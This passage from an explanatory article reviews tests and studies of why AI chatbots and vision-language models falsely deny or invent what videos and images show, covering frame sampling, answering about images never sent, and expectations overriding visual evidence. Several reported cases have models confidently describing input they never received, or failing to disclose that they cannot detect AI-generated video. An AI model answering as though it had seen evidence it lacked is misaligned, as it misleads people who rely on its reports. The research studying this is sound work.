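| Misplacing a real photograph | 1 | Grok took a traffic jam in Armenia for people leaving Crimea. |
| Getting statements, documents or reported events wrong | 6 | Grok misread a council lease notice as evidence of preparations for a government office. |

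Ten of the 33 entries concern real video, and only one involves a denial that the video was real. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated that denial even after Full Fact published its article. In other cases the articles helped. For instance, every model that had been wrong about a miscaptioned Green Party campaign video later answered correctly.

Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. It also asked about claims that had already attracted a fact-checker's attention, which are probably harder than most things people ask about videos. OpenAI objected that the developer interface differs from the ordinary ChatGPT experience, and that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. The second objection is important because a model that receives a link may get no frames at all. Even so, the models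 gave wrong answers when they could have said they hadn't seen the video.

Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims in a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact contacted it, and the charity's articles were by then online for Gemini to find. The result doesn't show how the website would have answered before they were published.

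### NewsGuard's test with Sora videos

*AI Fools Itself* (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard's analysts used Sora to make 20 videos based on false claims and removed the visible watermarks with a free online tool. They uploaded each video file to Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini and asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which made 40 tests per chatbot. Grok failed 38 (95 percent), ChatGPT 37 (92.5 percent) and Gemini 31 (78 percent).

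These figures mostly measure how often chatbots mistook fake footage for real, which is the opposite of calling real footage fake. All 20 videos were fake, so a chatbot that called every video AI-generated would have passed every test but been wrong about the Kirk footage. The analysts also counted a refusal to answer as a failure because it didn't tell the user the video was fake.

The test is good evidence that the chatbots could use what was on screen. When the analysts uploaded the same videos with their watermarks, the failure rate fell to 30 percent for Grok, 7.5 percent for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini, and the chatbots usually cited the watermark as evidence. But Grok mistook the Sora watermark on one video for the logo of "Sora News", a news organisation that doesn't exist.

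The chatbots rarely said that they couldn't reliably detect AI-generated video. ChatGPT disclosed this in 2.5 percent of tests, Gemini in 10 percent and Grok in 13 percent. Yet an OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated. When the analysts asked about a Sora video falsely claiming that British phones now come with a digital ID installed, ChatGPT replied that the video "does not appear to be AI-generated".

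## The first explanation: the model never received the evidence

The simplest explanation for a false denial is that the model had nothing relevant to look at. If the umbrella user's chatbot received only a link, or twenty stills that all missed the umbrella, it said "no" without the evidence it needed to answer.

This explanation fits how people use chatbots, since all or part of a video routinely fails to reach the model. The software may not open a link, may cap the number of frames, or may resend a conversation without its attachments. The explanation also works for a model with excellent vision, so it can account for denials of things any viewer would notice. But it assumes that a model without the video will answer anyway, in the same tone as a model that has it. If models reliably reported missing input, a firm "no" would be good evidence that the clip had arrived.

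### Answers about images nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, tested this assumption with still images. The researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions that each ask about an accompanying image, and sent them to models without any images. The set has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, satellite views, licence plates and handwritten notes. The only instruction they added was "Answer based on the image", for some questions that could also be read as general ones. GPT-5 then checked the replies, and any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty counted as a mirage.

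The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60 percent of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported the Texas licence plate "BYR 3342" from a photograph that didn't exist, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The researchers repeated the test but told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, as evaluations often do. Most models then produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time. This instruction is meant to keep a model's statements faithful to the picture, but it also implies that the model has been given one.

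These tests used the companies' developer interfaces. In the ordinary chat apps, the models noticed missing images more often, which the researchers attribute to added safeguards. But adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the question raised the apps' mirage rates to similar levels. The umbrella user would face the same conditions if the software told the model there was an attachment but failed to deliver it.

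Other tests have found the same behaviour. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports mirage rates of 57 to 75 percent for 14 models on 19,004 samples. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test using benchmark questions about charts with the images removed. GPT-5.1 Thinking still tried to answer about 34 percent of the questions. GPT-5.2 Thinking tried to answer 54 percent, and 89 percent when the prompt required a strict answer format.

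*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on video. It tested ten video models on short clips, and its benchmark includes 631 questions that the clips can't answer, such as the hair colour of a person wearing the camera on their head. GPT-6.1 Terra declined to answer 47.9 percent of these questions when it had the clip, but only 5.2 percent when the researchers removed it. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate fell from 39.4 to 15.8 percent. Both models were less likely to say they lacked evidence when the clip was missing, even though the prompt told them in both conditions to answer "based only on the video".

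### How well models score without the picture

A model that answers without the picture is often right, which makes the behaviour hard to notice. Asadi and colleagues measured this with a "mirage score":

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%.

Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the visual input. Two of the benchmarks use video: Video-MME (2,700 multiple-choice questions) and Video-MMMU (900 questions, most of them multiple-choice). Normally, the models received up to 50 frames per video. Without any frames or images, they kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy on average. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99 percent, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

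Part of this is luck, because a model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. If its normal accuracy is 80 percent, random guessing alone would give it a mirage score of 31. The rest must come from general knowledge, hints in the questions, patterns in how people write wrong options, and perhaps test questions that appeared in the training data. To test how well a model could do with text alone, the researchers trained a small language model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading models that were given the X-rays, and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

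Questions without answer options, which are closer to what people type into a chatbot, depend much more on the picture than multiple-choice questions do. When Zhang and colleagues took such questions, all answerable from a clip, and removed the clip, accuracy fell from 83–98 percent, depending on the model, to 24–42 percent.

Asadi and colleagues also compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 a question without its image. In one, they sent the question as if the image were attached. In the other, they said the image had been removed and told the model to take its best guess. The model was less accurate with this notice on all three benchmarks they used for this comparison. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 did better without the notice in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

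This result is surprising because GPT-5.1 had the same questions and options, and no image, in both conditions. If it had simply chosen the option the text made most likely, the notice should have made no difference. The researchers conclude that the model has at least two ways of answering. When told to guess, it reasons cautiously from what the question states. Without the notice, it behaves as though it had the image and describes what the image would plausibly show, drawing on associations it doesn't use when guessing. A "no" produced in the second way would sound like an observation, because the model would be treating the missing video as present.

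The drop could have other causes. The notice also asked GPT-5.1 to write down its reasons, and inviting a model to guess might make it put in less effort. The comparison covers only one model, and the researchers acknowledge they haven't identified the mechanism.

### Signs of a mirage inside the model

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for mirages in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They studied answers from models that had been given the image, to find out whether a model sometimes answers as if the image weren't there.

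They asked two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, each question with and without its image. If the two answers agreed and used similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like", since the image seemed to have made no difference. If the model's response without the image was that it couldn't answer, they labelled its answer with the image "non-mirage-like". They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the label from the model's activations. A probe could score well just by learning which topics tend to produce mirages. To prevent this, the researchers reworded each question four times and trained the probes on pairs of answers about the same image, one with each label.

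The basic probes predicted the label correctly 65 to 75 percent of the time for Ovis and 57 to 72 percent for Qwen, depending on the benchmark. Chance was 50 percent. A classifier given only the words of the answers was correct 58 to 67 percent of the time for Ovis and 45 to 59 percent for Qwen. The activations therefore seem to contain some information that the wording doesn't, but on one medical benchmark the probe for Ovis beat the classifier by only about one percentage point.

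Another kind of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 97 percent in its best case. The researchers had made the labels by comparing the answers with and without the image, so this probe may have scored so well largely by recovering their labelling rule.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text without using visual information. In the other, it builds a false internal picture and answers from that. Their main evidence is that the probes worked best on a radiology benchmark whose questions contain few clues to the answer, where a model would most need a false picture. They present this as a hypothesis and have not tested it by intervening on the activations.

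If mirages also occur when the image is present, missing input can't be the whole explanation. A model could receive the frame with the umbrella and still answer as if it had received nothing.

### Models that decline to answer

A model sometimes declines to answer when the image is missing. Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026), in *OneScene-Bench*, wrote 1,300 questions about pairs of photographs that show the same scene from different viewpoints, and put them to four open models without the photographs. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never said that they couldn't answer. Gemma-4-31B declined all 300 questions about whether two views were consistent, and 293 of 300 about which of two objects was closer to a third. But it declined only 21 of 700 questions about how many objects of some kind were in the scene, and gave a number for nearly all the rest.

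All three tasks required a bare answer, such as a single integer or "YES" or "NO", so a strict format didn't prevent Gemma from declining. The difference in Gemma's behavior between tasks is hard to explain, since it could neither count objects nor compare distances without the photographs. LLaVA-OneVision-2 answered "yes" to every consistency question with and without the photographs, and scored 50 percent each time.

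Models seem to detect a spoiled image more easily than a missing one. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave five open models an explicit "unknown" option. None chose it when there was no image, but two chose it about 80 percent of the time when the image was full of noise. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap with video. When they replaced the clip with a black one, GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73 percent of a sample of answerable questions, but when they sent no clip, it declined only 2.3 percent of all the answerable questions. A black clip gives the model input it can describe, which a missing clip does not.

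### From invented content to denial

Most of this evidence concerns invented content rather than denials, partly because of how Phantom-0 is designed. A question such as "What is the license plate number shown?" assumes that a plate is visible, so a model that accepts that assumption has to invent a number.

A mirage can consist of denials when the question allows a negative answer. In one Phantom-0 question, GPT-5 was asked to interpret a chest X-ray and say whether there were any abnormal findings. Its report included "No pleural effusion", meaning no fluid around the lungs. The same reply would have been a false denial if a patient had tried to upload an X-ray that did show fluid and the upload had failed.

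Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer a theory that covers both invention and denial. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer to a question about an image. A model that ignores the image pays a penalty equal to the information that the image adds once the question is known, written I(A; V | Q). If the question nearly gives the answer away, this penalty is close to zero. Ordinary training also includes no examples with missing images, so it never teaches the model what to do when there is no image. The researchers suppose that the model then averages over the images that its training makes likely:

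P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question),

where the sum runs over all those images.

For video, this predicts a false denial in the umbrella case. At the earlier rate of one red umbrella in twenty street videos, the model gives "no" a probability of 95 percent. When asked about a licence plate, the model invents a number because almost every likely image contains a plate.

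But the theory can also predict a "yes". Ahmed and colleagues point out that people usually ask about things that are visible, and that noteworthy images are more likely to end up in training data. Both would make the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether something is there. Asadi and colleagues found a bias of this kind when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without supplying any images, repeating the request 200 times for each kind. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model diagnosed disease more often overall.

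Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether missing input leads to "yes" or "no". In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked open models yes-or-no questions about whether a chest X-ray showed a particular finding. The table shows how often the models answered "yes" without an X-ray.

| Model | "Yes" answers without an X-ray |
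|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B-text, which accepts only text | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.1% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 1.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | None (it declined every question) |

The finding was present in about 60 percent of the cases, so most of the "no" answers from MedGemma-1.5-4B and Mistral were false denials. This is the most direct evidence that a model without an image can deny what the image shows. The missing X-ray made little difference for Mistral, however, because it said "yes" only 8.4 percent of the time even with the X-ray. The two MedGemma models leaned in opposite directions, so missing input alone doesn't determine the answer.

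The results for video are similarly mixed. Zhang and colleagues added a suggested answer to some questions, for instance asking what instrument a person was playing and then "Is it a guitar?" With the clip, Qwen3-VL-8B accepted the correct suggestion 94.5 percent of the time. Without the clip, it accepted correct suggestions 50 percent of the time and wrong ones 39.5 percent, so whether a suggestion was correct made little difference. LLaVA-Video-7B leaned towards "yes" and accepted correct and wrong suggestions equally often, at 79.5 percent. These questions were about what something is, and a model might behave differently when asked whether something appears at all.

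### When only some of the frames arrive

A model that receives a few frames can also lack the evidence it needs. Suppose the frames are D seconds apart and an event lasts L seconds. If the event is equally likely to begin at any moment between two frames, the wait from its beginning to the next frame is equally likely to be anything from zero to D. A frame catches the event if this wait is no longer than L, so

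P(at least one frame shows the event) = min(1, L/D).

If a model receives 64 frames spread evenly over a ten-minute video, the frames are 600/64 = 9.4 seconds apart. A one-second event has a 1/9.4 chance, or about 11 percent, of appearing in one of them. In the other 89 percent of cases, none of the frames shows the event.

Some events can't be recognized from one frame. A still of a raised hand, for example, doesn't show whether the person is waving. If an event lasts L seconds and frames are D seconds apart, the chance of getting at least two frames of it is L/D − 1, with a minimum of zero and a maximum of one. At 9.4 seconds between frames, a ten-second wave is certain to appear in at least one frame but has only a 7 percent chance of appearing in two.

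The table applies both formulas to a ten-minute video. The first three rows use the frame limits from Zhang and colleagues' tests, which gave GPT-6.1 Terra at most 32 frames, LLaVA-Video-7B 64, and Qwen3-VL-32B at most 120. Their clips lasted a minute or less, so these limits left out much less of each clip. The last row uses Gemini's default of one frame per second.

| Frames | Seconds between frames | One-second event in at least one frame | Five-second event in at least one frame | Ten-second event in at least two frames |
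|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18.8 | 5% | 27% | 0% |
| 64 | 9.4 | 11% | 53% | 7% |
| 120 | 5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 600 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An object that appears several times has more chances of being in a sampled frame. If a red umbrella appears five times for one second each, at unrelated moments, the chance that at least one of the 64 frames shows it is 1 − (1 − 1/9.4)⁵, or about 43 percent, compared with 53 percent for a single appearance of five seconds.

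These figures are upper limits on the detection probability in the formula for absence, because a model can also fail to recognise what a frame shows. They assume evenly spaced frames, so they don't apply when a model chooses which parts of a video to load, as in Gemini's newer mode. Such a model could catch the umbrella with very few frames, but only if it loads a segment in which the umbrella appears.

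A model that receives some frames may get even less indication that something is missing. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Terra declined 73 percent of questions about black clips, but only 40 percent of questions about normal clips that didn't contain the answer. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the figures were 43 and 27 percent. Most of the open models, but not GPT-6.1 Terra or Gemini 3.8 Flash, had particular trouble with events outside the recorded time. Even when the prompt explicitly allowed it to decline, InternVL3.5-8B declined 56 percent of unanswerable questions about things too small or blurred to make out, but only 14 percent of those about what happened before or after the clip. Unlike a blurred label, which is visible in the frame, an event before the recording leaves no gap in the picture. Neither does an umbrella that appears between two stills, although the researchers didn't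 test that case.

The sampling formula predicts how often a model will lack the evidence, but not whether missing frames caused a particular denial. To test that, researchers have to supply the missing frames and see whether the answer changes.

Missing frames also don't explain why the model sounds certain. A model without the video could say so, and some do. Zhang and colleagues asked three open models, Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B and VideoLLaMA3-7B, 100 unanswerable questions without any video. When told only to answer briefly and directly, the models declined 3 to 9 percent of the questions. When also given the option to guess tentatively or reply that the video didn't settle the matter, they declined every one. They had no video in either case, so the lack of evidence can't account for the difference.

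## The second explanation: expectations outweigh what the frames show

If the umbrella user's chatbot did receive the still from 1:12, with the woman and her umbrella in plain view, missing evidence can't explain why it said "no." The second explanation is that the model's prior expectation outweighed what the frame showed.

The way these models learn makes this plausible. Most street videos contain roughly what a language model would guess from the words "street video", so a model that relies on that guess during training is usually right. The explanation also accounts for the firm tone of a denial, because a strong expectation gives the model a definite answer. It also predicts that when models make mistakes, they should tend to report what usually happens. To test that prediction, researchers need pictures or videos in which the usual thing doesn't happen.

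### Impossible events in generated videos

Tong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Perception Collides with Priors*, built a test of this kind called TheaterBench. It consists of 984 videos, eight or ten seconds long, from the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The first 30 percent of each video looks normal, the middle 40 percent shows something impossible, and the rest looks normal again. In one, a man walks up to a microphone on a stage, the microphone turns into a screaming monster, and he recoils.

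The researchers asked three multiple-choice questions about each video, each with four options. The perception question describes the beginning and end of the video and asks what the video shows happening in between. The right answer is the impossible event, and one of the wrong options is the event most people would expect, such as a screech of feedback as the man adjusts the microphone. The common-sense question has the same options but tells the model to ignore the video, so the expected event becomes the right answer. The combined question asks which of four events occurs in the video and could occur in reality.

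A model that picks the expected event on the perception question has in effect denied that the impossible one happened. The table gives the percentage of right answers for eight of the eleven models and for people.

| | Perception | Common sense | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.7 | 81.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 76.6 | 26.3 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.1 | 96.8 | 69.3 |
| LLaVA-Video | 72.6 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
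| VideoChat-Flash | 70.3 | 28.5 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 41.2 | 72.4 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 30.6 | 70.9 | 51.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 28.8 | 61.3 | 32.7 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All eleven models scored at least 93.5 on the perception question when the whole video was normal, so the format wasn't the problem. InternVL3.5 scored 96.7 on normal videos but 28.8 on impossible ones. Missing frames are an unlikely cause. The researchers give a frame count for only one experiment, in which the models received eight frames. If these were evenly spaced, about three would show the impossible part.

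The perfect human score is unsurprising, because the researchers kept only questions that people had answered correctly. They also kept only questions on which a model without the video chose the expected event. This makes TheaterBench useful for detecting models that answer from expectation, but its scores don't measure how often expectation misleads a model about ordinary footage.

To test whether InternVL3.5 simply avoids strange answers, the researchers replaced each video with a written description of at least 2,000 tokens, including a passage of 30 to 50 words that described the impossible event. The model's perception score rose from 28.8 to 99.2, so it has no general reluctance to choose an impossible event. Tong and colleagues conclude that the model fails to balance conflicting information from video and language. But a model that couldn't make out the event in the frames would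 produce the same result, because the description names the event in words close to those of the right option, whereas with the video the model has to recognise the event itself.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the model had taken in the frames. In visual contrastive decoding, software runs the model on the real video and on a black one, then pushes the answer away from the one the model favours for the black video. This raised InternVL3.5's perception score from 28.8 to 63.2. The method would have had nothing to amplify if the real video had made no difference to the model's preferences. Some of the gain may be artificial, though, because the expected event is always wrong on this question, so any push away from it tends to help.

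The researchers also ran the method in reverse, at a setting where the real video cancels out of the formula and only the model's answers to the black video remain. InternVL3.5 then picked the impossible event 2.3 percent of the time and LLaVA-Video 3.8 percent. The real video therefore raised InternVL3.5's score by about 26 points and LLaVA-Video's by about 69, so even InternVL3.5, which had the lowest perception score, was using the video to some extent.

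Asking for written reasoning lowered the perception scores, from 28.8 to 13.1 for InternVL3.5 and from 72.6 to 60.6 for LLaVA-Video, while both models improved on the common-sense question. Tong and colleagues suggest that the extra text distracts the model from the video. A longer instruction to rely strictly on the visual evidence didn't help either. InternVL3.5 stayed at about 28, and LLaVA-Video fell to 62.7. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026), which uses 400 synthetic scenes such as a rabbit chasing a tiger, reports that written reasoning improved accuracy but also led models to reject what a scene showed because it broke physical laws.

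Some models made the opposite mistake. LLaVA-Video, Qwen-VL-Max and VideoChat-Flash all scored above 70 on perception but below 30 on common sense, although they scored almost perfectly on common sense when the video was normal. They apparently kept following the video when told to ignore it, which Tong and colleagues call "perceptual inertia". So expectations don't always outweigh what the frames show in a video model. Eight of the eleven models chose the impossible event in more than half of the videos, and Gemini 3 Flash missed it in only about one in eight.

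### Real clips in the wrong place

The events in TheaterBench are impossible, but most things that chatbots deny are merely unexpected. NOAH, the benchmark of spliced videos by Lee and colleagues, comes closer to that case because it uses real footage. They made nine versions of each of 1,000 videos, varying where they inserted a clip (start, middle or end) and how similar it was to its surroundings (very similar, moderately similar or dissimilar). The resulting 9,000 videos average 199 seconds. Each inserted clip was at least an eighth as long as the original video, to keep frame sampling from skipping it.

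The researchers first asked models to describe the videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash invented or misinterpreted at least one event in 44 percent of its descriptions and left out at least one original event in 57 percent. GPT-4o's figures were 49 and 86 percent. The open models invented or misinterpreted events in 67 to 89 percent of their descriptions, and nearly all of them left something out in more than 90 percent.

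If these errors come from a preference for a coherent story, which Lee and colleagues call a "narrative prior", models should omit the inserted clip more often than the original events. Eleven of the 15 models did. GPT-4o omitted 40 percent of the inserted events and 26 percent of the original ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash omitted 19 and 15 percent. The other four models omitted inserted events slightly less often than original ones.

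A model can leave many events out of its descriptions and still rarely deny them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B omitted 35 percent of the inserted events, but when the researchers asked it directly whether particular events occurred, it got 97 percent of the question pairs right. It had evidently noticed most of the clips it didn't mention. GPT-4o got 70 percent of the pairs right, Gemini 2.5 Flash 69 percent and LongVA, an older open model, 4 percent. Each pair has one question whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", so a model that always gives the same answer fails, whichever answer it gives. The scores therefore don't show how many of the errors were denials.

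The researchers tested three older models on the inserted clip alone and then inside the longer video to isolate the effect of the surrounding story. Accuracy on the direct questions fell from 68 to 58 percent for Video-LLaVA, from 75 to 65 for LLaVA-NeXT-Video and from 94 to 83 for LLaVA-OneVision. But the models received eight frames of the clip when it was alone and only one in the longer video, so the drop could come from the story, from seeing fewer frames of the clip, or from both. Showing the models that single frame by itself would have been a fairer comparison.

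One result fits the story explanation poorly. A preference for coherence should make a model drop the clips that fit least, yet LLaVA-OneVision omitted inserted clips more often when they closely resembled the rest of the video. Perhaps it failed to tell them apart from the surrounding scenes and merged them. Video-LLaVA's errors depended more on where in the video the clip appeared.

More frames helped some models but not others. Going from eight frames to 64 cut mPLUG-Owl3's omissions of inserted events from 57 to 34 percent, so too little evidence probably caused many of those omissions. LLaVA-NeXT-Video omitted about 76 percent of inserted events with either number of frames, even though its omissions of original events fell from 53 to 47 percent. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's expectations persistently outweigh what the clip shows. That may be right, but the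 model may also be poor at using extra frames of a short clip. Tests that supply the relevant frames directly can better check that possibility.

### Extra legs and altered logos

Still pictures allow tighter control, since a single image contains all the evidence. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They then asked five models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, were among the strongest of early 2025.

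These models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy on the counting questions averaged 17.05 percent across seven kinds of picture, and 75.7 percent of their answers were the number that would have been right for the familiar version. For animals, they were right 2 percent of the time and gave the familiar number 94 percent of the time. They also answered only 25 percent of yes-or-no questions about altered pictures correctly, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" Answering "yes" about a five-legged puma comes very close to falsely denying the fifth leg.

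When the researchers removed the backgrounds, accuracy rose to 38 percent and the share of expected answers fell to 35 percent. This is strong evidence that the surroundings triggered the expected answer, because the thing to be counted was still there. But other wrong answers rose from about 7 percent to 27 percent, so the models often miscounted even when they didn't give the expected answer.

People make the same mistake when they get only a glimpse. Those who saw an altered animal for a fifth of a second counted its legs correctly half of the time and gave the familiar number 34 percent of the time. With two seconds, they were right 94 percent of the time. The models weren't limited to a glimpse. When Vo and colleagues asked o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7 how confident they were in their answers, they reported 91 percent on average.

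The 17 percent figure describes models from 2025, and GPT-5, which the researchers added later, reached 31 percent. It scored 85 percent on altered chessboards but 5 percent on altered animals. Moondream-2B, a tiny model trained to point at objects, got 74 percent of the animals right. A model's training can therefore matter more than its size when it has to count what is there.

### When the same pull produces a false "yes"

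An expectation can also make a model report something that isn't there. *MissingBench-Verified* tests models on pictures with an essential part removed, such as an aeroplane's horizontal stabiliser. On the original photographs, the ten models said the part was visible 93 to 98 percent of the time. After the edit, they correctly answered "not visible" between 44 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 75 percent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of the time. Claude hedged in 40 percent of cases, calling the missing part "visible but hard to see".

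Contrary evidence helped less than one might expect. When the researchers added a simulated object detector result in which the part wasn't found, GPT-5.2 improved only from 58 to 64 percent, though Qwen 3.5 Plus rose from 48 to 66, and to 74 when the result arrived after its first answer. Cropping tools made little difference to the three models that had them. One model cropped a picture of an aeroplane so that the stabiliser was obviously missing, then concluded that the crop had cut it off. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort had no significant effect.

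The test has only 118 pictures and is presented as a demonstration that the problem exists, not as a measure of how common it is. But it helps to distinguish expectation from a general preference for one answer. Expectation can explain both why a model denies the umbrella and why these models make errors about the missing parts. A general leaning towards "no" could explain the first error, but it would have made the models more accurate about the missing parts.

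### A proposed mechanism and a correction

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to find where in a model the error arises. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, and with POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a given object appears in a photograph. The error could arise in LLaVA-1.5's image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, or in its language model, which writes the answer.

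The researchers tested the encoder on the questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. They compared the encoder's representation of each picture with its representation of the phrase "A photo of a [object]", and counted the object as detected if the two were similar enough. This method was right 83 percent of the time, so they concluded that the encoder can detect objects that the full model gets wrong.

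Ren and colleagues then compared the model's answer probabilities with and without the picture. Their main measure, KL divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. It averaged 1.20 when LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly and 0.46 when it answered wrongly, so the picture changed the probabilities less when the answer was wrong. They infer that the language model's expectations dominated the output even though the encoder had picked up the object.

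Their correction amplifies whatever difference the picture makes. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. NoLan computes the scores twice and combines them:

corrected score = score with picture + α × (score with picture − score from text alone).

In the simpler version, α is 1. Suppose that the question alone puts "no" ahead of "yes" by 2 points in the umbrella case, and that a frame showing the umbrella narrows the lead to 0.5. The model would still answer "no", with a probability of about 62 percent if those were the only two options. The corrected lead is 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1, which raises the probability of "yes" to 73 percent. If the frames missed the umbrella and the lead stayed at 2, the corrected lead would also be 2. The method can therefore correct the answer only if the frames contain evidence that the model underweights.

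The second version sets α between 0.8 and 1.6 for each word, using higher values when the picture has changed the probabilities only slightly. On one set of POPE questions, it raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3 to 87.1 percent. The largest gain across the three older models in the main tests was 8.4 percentage points.

### Does the encoder's information count as seeing?

The case for this explanation depends on inferring that the model saw the umbrella because the encoder has information about it. This inference is weaker than it looks. The pixels of a video file also contain that information, but a model doesn't see the umbrella merely by receiving the file. The information has to be in a form that the language model can use, and the model has to use it in answering.

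Ren and colleagues' encoder test doesn't establish even the first step. They report that the encoder method found 98 percent of the objects that were present, and that 84 percent of its detections were correct. Together with its accuracy of 83 percent, those figures imply that the object was present in about 82 percent of the questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong, so about four in five of LLaVA-1.5's errors on these questions were false denials. A rule that always answered "present" would have scored 82 percent, almost as well as the encoder method. When the object was absent, the encoder method recognised this only about 15 percent of the time. The test is therefore weak evidence that the encoder contains the information, though it may well do so.

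The comparison of probabilities can also be interpreted another way. If LLaVA-1.5 had failed to recognise the object, its probabilities with the picture would also have stayed close to those for the text alone. Low divergence is therefore consistent both with a model that overrides the evidence and with one that never recognised it.

Vo and colleagues have better evidence, from probes trained on the activations of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, to tell four-legged from five-legged animals. The probes were right 95 percent of the time on the encoder's output and 89 percent on the language model's last layer, so information about the extra leg was still present just before the answer. Yet the full model was right 50 percent of the time, which is chance level, and output "4" for nearly every five-legged animal.

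Even so, a probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples to answer one question, and it may find patterns that the model has never learned to use. It may even have learned to detect traces of the image editing that produced the fifth legs. The researchers' control also suggests that expectation explains only part of the gap between what a probe can read and what the model answers. On pictures of four or five plain rectangles, where there is no familiar number to expect, the probe on the last layer was right every time, but the full model was right only 66 percent of the time.

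Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) applied probes to video in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. They distinguish information that a model never encodes from information that it encodes and then overrides. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes could read the overridden information at the encoder, but their accuracy fell to chance in the late layers of the language model. For information that was never encoded, accuracy was near chance throughout. A correction applied near the output, such as NoLan's, could help only with overridden information.

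Sethuraman and colleagues describe information that fades, whereas in Vo and colleagues' result the last layer still held the leg count. Both groups describe their results as priors overriding the evidence, but information that fades may call for a different remedy from information that survives unused. Because their probes for the encoder and the language model had different inputs, Sethuraman and colleagues rely mainly on the trend within the language model. To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers would have to alter that information inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

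### From impossible events to ordinary ones

A red umbrella is an ordinary thing to see in a street video, so expectations should matter much less there than in TheaterBench. Suppose, as before, that one street video in twenty has a red umbrella, and that what the model detects in a frame is 100 times as likely if the umbrella is there as if it isn't. The probability of an umbrella then rises from 5 percent to 84 percent. Evidence of the same strength would raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to only about one in 10,000. A model could therefore weigh the evidence correctly and still doubt that a microphone turned into a monster, although TheaterBench's questions are about what the video shows, not whether such things happen.

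If the umbrella is only a small red blur, the frame might be just ten times as likely with an umbrella as without one, and the probability of an umbrella would then be about 34 percent. "No" would be the better guess, but the model shouldn't state it firmly. The first two explanations can therefore combine in one denial, when poor frames leave the model with weak evidence and an ordinary expectation outweighs it. To deny an umbrella in plain view, the model would have to give the frame far too little weight.

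Altered everyday footage offers a partial test of whether this happens. Sethuraman and colleagues reversed videos of ordinary scenes, such as cooking, reordered their steps or removed a step. They report that models tended to describe the usual sequence instead of the one shown. The people and objects in these videos are ordinary, but the changes still go against what a viewer would expect. Also, a model that describes a missing step is inventing an event rather than denying one.

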